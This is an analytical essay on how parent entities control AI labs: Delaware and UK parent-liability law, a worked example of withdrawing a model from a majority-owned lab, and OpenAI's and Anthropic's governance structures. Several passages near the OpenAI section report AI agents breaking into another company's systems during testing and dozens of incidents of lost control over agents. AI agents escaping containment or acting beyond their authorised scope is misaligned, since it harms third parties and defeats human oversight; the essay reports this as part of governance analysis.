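A parent can be protected by a contract or by the company's charter. Changing the contract normally requires the parent's consent. The company can always amend its charter, though the charter can make this harder by requiring a very large majority or a separate vote of the parent's shares. Neither fully protects the parent if managers sign a compute commitment without permission. Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, a contract is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it. A stockholder can ask a court to stop the contract, and the court may set it aside if all the parties are before the court and doing so would be equitable. The supplier can then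 be compensated, but not for its expected profits.

### The duty to monitor

Directors have a duty to find out what their company is doing. The Court of Chancery set out this duty in Caremark (1996), after a health-care company had paid about $250 million over alleged violations of rules on payments for patient referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. He was approving a settlement, so he did not have to rule on liability, but the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in Stone v. Ritter (2006).

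Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) strengthened directors' duty to monitor. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell had killed three people. According to the complaint, the company's board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and managers had not told the board about warning signs. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, supported an inference that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor a "mission critical" risk. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the directors were liable.

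The parent's directors have a duty to set up a reporting system and respond to warnings in good faith. This duty extends to subsidiaries because a subsidiary's misconduct can harm the parent. In Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou (2020), the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed that directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had ignored warnings about a subsidiary that illegally repackaged cancer drugs. For a parent whose main business is AI, the safety of its subsidiaries' models is probably mission critical too. The duty does not give directors any new power over the subsidiary or require them to stop every risky release.

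### How control can make a parent liable

A parent may hesitate to get closely involved in a subsidiary's operations because it could become liable for harm those operations cause. In *Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluting chemical plant in Michigan, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's pollution if a court can pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the subsidiary's separate legal status because the parent has misused it. The parent is also liable if it operated the plant itself, by managing or directing the work related to pollution.

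The Court held that sharing directors with the subsidiary or supervising its budget was not enough to make the parent liable. It presumed that people who held posts at both companies were acting for the subsidiary when they did its work. But one of the parent's employees, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a large part in managing the plant's environmental problems, and the Court sent the case back so the lower courts could examine his role. The ruling interpreted a pollution statute, so it does not settle who would be liable for an AI model, but it gives a parent a reason to leave technical decisions to the subsidiary's own staff.

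In Vedanta v. Lungowe (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine owned by a subsidiary of Vedanta, a UK company, had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court held that they had an arguable case that Vedanta itself owed them a duty of care. The duty depended on how far Vedanta had taken over, supervised or advised on the relevant operations. Its published statements about its responsibility for environmental standards across the group helped the villagers, and the judges noted that a parent can incur a duty by claiming to supervise a subsidiary even if it does not. The court allowed the claim to proceed in England because there was a real risk that the villagers would not obtain justice in Zambia. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Vedanta was liable.

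In Okpabi v. Shell (2021), the same court let Nigerian communities proceed with a claim against Shell's parent company over oil spills from a subsidiary's pipelines, again without finding the parent liable. It held that the Court of Appeal had examined the evidence too closely for such an early stage. It also rejected any general rule that issuing group-wide policies can never create a duty of care. Control over the subsidiary was only a starting point, and the question was how far the parent had taken over or shared the management of the activity.

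Under these cases, approving a budget or appointing directors is fairly safe for a parent. It takes on more risk if it runs the safety tests itself, or publishes a safety policy and says that it enforces the policy throughout the group. But a parent that stays out of safety altogether may have trouble meeting its own duty to monitor. A reasonable compromise is for the parent to require regular reports and keep the right to block releases, while the subsidiary designs and runs the tests.

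### Withdrawing a model from a 60%-owned subsidiary

Suppose Parent owns 60% of Lab, a Delaware company, and outside investors own the other 40%. One of Lab's models makes $1 billion a year in profit. Parent decides the model is dangerous and tells Lab to withdraw it. Lab's directors refuse.

The parent cannot withdraw the AI model itself. Even under the English model articles, it would lack the 75% of the votes needed to direct the board. It can, however, remove the directors and elect new ones. In Delaware, a majority holder can usually do this by written consent without waiting for a meeting, though a staggered board could delay it.

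Courts may review how a parent uses its votes. In Sears Hometown (2024), a controlling shareholder had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a liquidation. The Court of Chancery held that he must not use his votes to harm the company or its minority shareholders, whether knowingly or through gross negligence. The court upheld his intervention because he had believed in good faith that the liquidation would destroy value. A parent that honestly believes a model is dangerous, and keeps a record of its reasons, would have a good defence against such a claim.

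The new directors must then make the decision themselves. They can justify it by the risk of lawsuits, regulation or damage to Lab's reputation, because avoiding any of these is a rational business purpose. They would be at greater legal risk if they said that shareholders' interests did not matter. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the Court of Chancery refused to let the controllers of Craigslist, an ordinary for-profit company, defend a measure by arguing that the company should not aim to increase its value for stockholders. If Lab were a public benefit corporation, its directors could give its public purpose more weight.

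Withdrawal costs Parent $600 million a year through its shares and costs the other investors $400 million. If Parent gains nothing in return, the other investors have a weak claim. *Sinclair* describes an earlier case, Getty Oil v. Skelly Oil, in which a subsidiary lost its quota of imported crude oil because of its parent's control. The parent received none of the lost quota, so the court applied the business judgment rule. Under that rule, the other investors would have to show bad faith or a decision with no rational purpose.

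The other investors have a stronger case if Parent sells a competing model. Suppose that Lab's former customers move to that model and bring Parent $700 million a year in profit. Parent is now $100 million better off overall, while the others still lose $400 million. This looks like self-dealing even if the danger is real, and Parent would have to prove that the withdrawal was fair unless a properly independent committee or the disinterested investors had approved it. The same problem would arise if Parent gained only $300 million and was worse off overall, because the other investors would not share that gain.

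The investors would probably sue on Lab's behalf, and any damages would then go to Lab. They would need evidence of Parent's motives, but McGuireWoods notes that the 2025 act also restricted stockholders' right to demand a company's books and records. Parent could avoid future disputes by buying out the investors, but this would take Lab private, so Parent would need both kinds of approval or have to prove the price was fair.

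A charter clause written before the investors bought their shares would change much of this if it required Lab to stop offering a model within, say, two days of written notice from Parent. An ordinary veto would not be enough, because it only prevents new action and the model is already on sale. Under the clause, Lab's directors could comply without Parent having to replace them and, if Laster's reading is right, without breaching their duties. A weaker clause could leave the decision to the directors but change what they may consider, as OpenAI's charter does for safety decisions. Parent could also use a contract under section 122(18), as long as the charter did not contradict it.

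The clause would not give Parent unlimited control. Section 122(18) sets aside the rule that the board manages the company, but its text does not release a controlling shareholder from its fiduciary duty. If Parent used the clause to help its own competing model, the investors could still claim self-dealing. The clause also would not cancel Lab's contracts, so Lab would still owe its suppliers for the compute and might owe damages to customers.

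If Parent waits until after the investors buy in, it can probably still pass the amendment with its 60%, but the investors could challenge the clause as a benefit that Parent gave itself. If Lab later raises enough outside money to reduce Parent's stake to 40%, Parent can no longer pass the amendment or replace the board on its own, though a clause already in the charter would still apply.

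## OpenAI: foundation control of a company that raises its own money

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group, the developer of ChatGPT, but supplies almost none of its money. OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation that pays for compute from its revenue and investors' capital. The Foundation appoints its directors. Because the Foundation cannot influence the company by withholding funding, it relies on voting rights, reserved powers and a committee that can stop the release of a model.

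### A charity with a commercial subsidiary

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. When it applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, it told the US tax authority that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, and that Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

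The nonprofit managed this subsidiary and could put its mission ahead of profit in every decision. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. But the nonprofit's share of the subsidiary's funding must have been close to zero. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

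### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. It had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote to stop it. But almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and some investors considered suing. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who dismissed him left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026).

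The board lost because it could not run a laboratory without the people who built the models. Microsoft could offer those people jobs and compute, so if the board had held out, it might have been left controlling a company with almost no staff. The nonprofit had kept its legal authority, but other people had come to own or supply nearly everything the laboratory needed.

The board's own mistakes may have contributed to the result. It gave staff and investors little explanation, and a fuller one might have persuaded more of them to stay. One episode is not enough to separate the two causes, but it suggests that a parent may find it easier to halt one release than to remove a popular chief executive, because staff who disagree with the halt still keep their jobs, shares and colleagues.

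### The 2025 recapitalisation

Investors later gained leverage over OpenAI's structure without votes. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits, The Conversation reports. That December, OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the whole business and leave the nonprofit with charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee that campaigned against the change, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the plan would have given the nonprofit no more power than any other minority shareholder.

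The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to challenge OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped the plan after they intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI completed a revised recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26% of the new company's equity.

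That stake made the Foundation very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which shows about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Its percentage stake has probably fallen since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that it would be 22.3% if investors received newly issued shares for all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026. A proposed 5% stake for the US government could reduce it further.

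The Foundation could sell shares and put the proceeds into the company, but refusing would have little effect, since other investors are offering far more. Owning the shares also gives the Foundation a financial interest in fast growth. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the Foundation towards speed when it decides whether a model is safe to release. The warrant strengthens an incentive the Foundation already has, because almost all of its wealth is in one company and a costly delay could reduce it.

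### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The main public record of the Foundation's powers is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In it, OpenAI made commitments and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed not to object to the recapitalisation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained largely the same commitments. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum without the other's consent, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute about it.

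Under clause 2, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. It can also remove them. These rights do not depend on how much of the company's equity the Foundation owns, so OpenAI can sell more ordinary shares to investors without weakening the Foundation's rights. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Under clause 19, the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would materially reduce its Class N rights.

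The company's other shareholders also have a limited power to remove directors. *Not For Private Gain* cites a provision in the public charter that lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Assuming one vote per share, the others need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds if the Foundation holds 26%, and about 86% if it holds 22.3%. They could remove three directors a year from a board of nine, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

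After the latest appointment, in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation voted to replace that board, most of its own directors would be voting to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to dismiss the company's directors means little if these shared directors are loyal mainly to the company. One advantage of the overlap is that most of the Foundation's board hears about large decisions when the company's board does. But when those nine directors vote on a compute contract, they do so as directors of a company that has to consider its stockholders' returns.

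### Six reserved powers, none over spending

Clause 7 lists six things that the company cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states its mission;
- sell its material assets, or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of control;
- issue more Class N shares;
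- create or issue other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that does particular harm to the holder of the Class N shares.

These powers protect the structure of control, but none expressly covers the annual budget, borrowing, compute commitments or the creation of subsidiaries. Delaware companies can grant vetoes over most of these decisions, as Moelis did. A chip supplier would need the Foundation's approval to get a vote on OpenAI's directors, but not if it wanted only payment.

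The list may be incomplete, because Clause 7 applies "as further described in definitive documents" and some of OpenAI's agreements with the Foundation are private. Delaware law now allows vetoes by contract, so a private agreement could give the Foundation a say over large purchases. But nothing in the memorandum suggests that such an agreement exists, and the attorneys general had good reason to record such an important power if they had obtained it.

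The Foundation might have good reasons not to want a veto over spending. A charity with a small staff is poorly equipped to judge whether a data-centre lease is good value, and investors might pay less for shares in a company that needed a charity's permission to buy chips. But once the company has large compute bills, it is under more pressure to release models. If the Foundation can object only once a model is ready, it must object when delay is most expensive.

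### OpenAI's compute plans and its finances

In November 2025, just after the recapitalisation, Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly gave investors a lower figure, about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things, and part of the capacity comes through ventures such as Stargate, a data-centre project with outside partners. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Until OpenAI publishes the filing, outsiders cannot tell how much of the total it could cancel.

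Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year. A headline summary beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance at nearly 20% below the company's projections. Earlier in the year, finance chief Sarah Friar had reportedly worried that revenue might not grow fast enough to pay for future compute contracts.

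OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs. By November, OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian trade-press report. That $11 billion would cover about three months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate.

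OpenAI is therefore self-funding only because outsiders keep covering its losses. They can restrain its spending by refusing to provide more money, as Jensen expected, but they have little reason to ask whether building a new data centre will commit OpenAI to releasing models faster than the Foundation thinks safe.

If the company wants to sign a $100 billion compute contract and the Foundation objects, none of the Foundation's listed powers lets it block the contract directly. It can try to persuade the company's directors and, if they persist, replace them before they sign. If the Foundation objects to a model instead, its safety committee can order the company to hold the model back without replacing any directors.

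The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the memorandum, gives as its main example of alleged self-dealing a $20 billion agreement with the chip maker Cerebras, made about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. Those stakes alone do not prove wrongdoing, because Delaware law can protect such a deal if informed directors with no stake in it approve. But the Foundation's six listed powers gave it no separate veto over the deal.

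### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation has much more authority over safety. Clause 8 requires the company's charter to make its directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in "safety and security issues". Those interests seem to include the Foundation's own. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have no such duty, as Not For Private Gain warned in a letter before the deal. The mission came first in every decision at the subsidiary OpenAI set up in 2019, but directors of the new company balance it against profit except in safety and security.

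Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks clearly counts, but buying a data centre probably does not. A director could still argue that a financial commitment large enough to force OpenAI to release models early is a safety issue. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the term.

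Clause 9 places the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation's board. The committee's authority comes from a written resolution of September 2024 and a contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general, but neither document is public. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but under clause 10 the chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety.

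The committee oversees how OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates" develop and deploy models. This covers OpenAI Group and should cover the subsidiaries that OpenAI Group controls, so the company cannot escape oversight just by moving a model into a new subsidiary. The public text of the memorandum does not define control, so the committee's reach is less certain when OpenAI shares control with partners, as it may in The Deployment Company, a venture that helps businesses use OpenAI's models. The phrase excludes partners that OpenAI does not control, even if they have their own rights to a model. Partners can deploy OpenAI's models themselves, as Microsoft did in a 2022 test.

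Clause 11 lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is the Foundation's strongest power over deployment, since the committee doesn't have to find that the company has broken a rule. It is less clear whether the power extends to training. The wording could mean that the committee can do no more than halt a release, and so could not stop a dangerous training run. Alternatively, the committee might be able to stop one through its approval right under clause 9, which covers safety and security actions in general and mentions development as well as deployment. The unpublished contract may settle the question.

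### The committee's record

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified about its work in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer who accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and he reported no resistance from the company.

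This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's power over releases works in practice, and the requests for data may have mattered as much as the formal delays. But Kolter does not say in his quoted remarks which models the committee held back, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very costly, such as cancelling a major product.

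OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The article does not credit the committee with the decision, so the pause is better evidence of how OpenAI's managers act than of how its parent oversees them.

Clause 14 gave the Foundation a year to have a second director, in addition to the committee's chair, who was not on the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He has since worked on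 testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He keeps his government post but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

Christiano brings technical knowledge and some independence to the committee, but he does not change the balance of the full board much, since only two of its eleven members have no duties to the company. The other nine could presumably change the committee's membership if they disagreed with it, though clause 11 requires the Foundation to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority.

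A committee of part-time directors also needs staff to read test results and question engineers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to oversee the company. Observer reported that the hires the Foundation announced in March 2026 were for grants and operations, including heads of life sciences and AI resilience, a finance chief and a director of operations. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

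At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor's description is partly reasonable, since the company has the engineers and should run its own tests. But the committee still needs someone who can tell it whether the tests were any good and does not report to the managers who want to release the model.

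Clause 13 offers a way to get such people. The company must give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The parent therefore depends on its subsidiary for the means to supervise it. Staff on loan from the company may also hesitate to criticise colleagues they will later rejoin. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced another possible source of information. Four outside organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. If their findings go straight to the committee, it will depend less on what managers choose to tell it.

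After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. The chair has a right to see the information the company board receives, but this is of little use if managers have not told that board either. A right to hear directly from safety teams, with a deadline for reporting serious incidents, would be more reliable.

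### Two safety frameworks

OpenAI has two published documents on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Preparedness Framework is its older and broader policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. It published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with a California law, SB 53, and with the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain compared the two:

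| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models covered | Includes models in use only inside OpenAI | Mostly models available outside OpenAI |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
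| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |

Under SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, which here means the narrower document. Not For Private Gain takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the rest of the Preparedness Framework. A more charitable explanation is that lawyers often advise companies to promise regulators only what the law requires and to keep stricter policies voluntary. The difference matters to the safety committee when OpenAI uses a model internally before releasing it, because only the voluntary policy clearly covers that stage.

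The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. The April 2025 version predates the recapitalisation, so it does not mention the two separate boards or the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI meant to update it before any model reached a critical level of capability, but had not published the update when it announced in September 2026 that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. By then it had paused some of the work on Astra and promised new safeguards and a revised framework. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with recognising the problem but objects that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have had. The committee can act without either framework, because clause 11 lets it go beyond OpenAI's thresholds, but its members have less to measure a model against without a current standard.

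### Charges against OpenAI and its replies

OpenAI's critics have long doubted that its charitable structure restrains it. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles (OpenAI, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). When OpenAI recapitalised that October, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had obtained concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

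Some critics question the directors' independence. Clause 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten people who were on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 lead banks that are OpenAI customers. Such ties are common on corporate boards, and a director who buys from OpenAI could want it to be careful, but the ties matter more here because the same directors are supposed to represent the public.

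Critics have also emphasized that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, and The Conversation treats the change as a significant shift. The legal effect is probably small, because clause 3 ties the company to the mission stated in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, otherwise a severe critic, rates OpenAI as compliant with that clause.

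The most serious challenge came on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company, alleging that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those numbers are right, an important question for the case is how many of the incidents the safety committee knew about.

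OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

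The suit relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, so California does not have to prove a breach of the memorandum. It seeks court orders, repayment of any improper profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It also names the Foundation as a defendant, which exposes the parent to penalties over testing that its subsidiary carried out. The Foundation could argue that it did not run the tests, but that would be hard to reconcile with its public claim to govern safety across all of OpenAI.

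Clause 17 requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and OpenAI could use that report to answer some of these questions. The clause sets no date for the first report, but the first anniversary of the recapitalisation was 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not published a report by September and does not appear to have done so by early December. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee has used its powers, what staff and money the committee has, and whether the Foundation's rights will survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI hopes to complete in 2027.

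## Anthropic: a trust and a founders' share over a growing business

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders controls most other stockholder votes. The trust is a parent because it can decide who runs Anthropic. Its power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But Anthropic pays for compute with its revenue and investors' capital, so the trust's funding share is zero.

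Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. It priced about 980 million shares at $83 each, $5 above the top of its planned range, for a record total of $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The banks running the sale had an option on another $12.2 billion of shares (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

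### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides votes and money among five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, now four of seven directors | None |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of general stockholder votes | None |
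| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Zvi lists Google and Amazon among the holders of Class N shares. Each has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but its Class N shares give it no vote in director elections. If either sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares and gain a vote.

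Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that legal form does not make directors directly accountable for how they weigh the public interest against profit. Late in 2023 the trust chose only one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security.

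The trust's majority of four seats out of seven may not be fully secure. Anthropic's filing gives the trust authority to elect and remove these directors "generally", and Zvi says the rules for one of the four seats are trickier than for the others. Without that seat, the trust would choose only three of the seven directors.

The founders' share is much newer. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure modelled on that of Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. A company called Founder LLC now holds the single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic can therefore sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' control.

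Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Ordinary shareholders can then decide the result, but otherwise they cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose.

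The founders also own Class A shares. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, worth about $141 billion at the offer price, or roughly $20 billion per founder. Together, the founders hold about an eighth of the company's value and more than half of the general vote.

### Who approves compute contracts and model releases

Anthropic's board and managers, not its stockholders, normally decide on data-centre leases and product launches. The cover of Anthropic's filing lists no veto for the trust or the founders over budgets, compute commitments, borrowing, subsidiaries or model releases. The charter could add detail, but according to Libnanews, the trust appoints directors and gives advice rather than setting strategy in the directors' place.

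| Decision | Trust | Founder LLC | Other Class A holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing the four Class T directors | Decides | No vote | No vote |
| Electing the other three directors | No vote | Decides | Minority vote |
| General stockholder votes | No vote | Decides if a simple majority is enough | Minority vote |
| Budgets, compute commitments, borrowing and subsidiaries | No direct vote, but can replace four directors | No direct vote, but can replace three directors | No direct vote |
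| Model releases and safety policy | No direct vote, but can replace four directors | No direct vote, but can replace three directors | No direct vote |

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to sign a $100 billion lease and the trust objects. The trust can first try to persuade the four Class T directors, who can defeat the lease in a four-to-three board vote if they agree. If they don't, the trust can remove them and elect others before the company signs, though the new directors would still have to make their own decision. The founders could not save the lease through a general stockholder vote, because they have no vote on the Class T seats.

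The same steps apply to a model release, except that the trust may have much less time. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without replacing anyone, but the trust has no disclosed power to do so. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, but it belongs to the company's board. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

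The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive either. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, even once it gained the power to elect most of the board. The directors it elects could presumably dismiss him, since boards normally choose senior managers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its safety measures to what its models can do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the November filing includes a new warning to investors that Anthropic might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. The policy is the company's own, so its board or managers can presumably change the threshold unless the charter or another agreement prevents them. A trust that disagreed would again have to work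 through the directors it elects.

### How the founders could overrule the trust

Critics questioned the trust's power well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could use.

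The October prospectus gives the founders more of this power. Zvi reads it as letting them overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes probably come from their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If Zvi and Fortune are both right, the listing has moved much of the power to end the trust's control from outside investors to people who work at the company.

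This power matters because it would let the founders, with the employees' help, overrule the trust without going through the board. Charter amendments start with the board, so the Class T directors could refuse to propose one that reduced the trust's rights. The founders could likewise vote down an amendment that reduced their own rights, and the trust has no similar way to overrule them and take their share.

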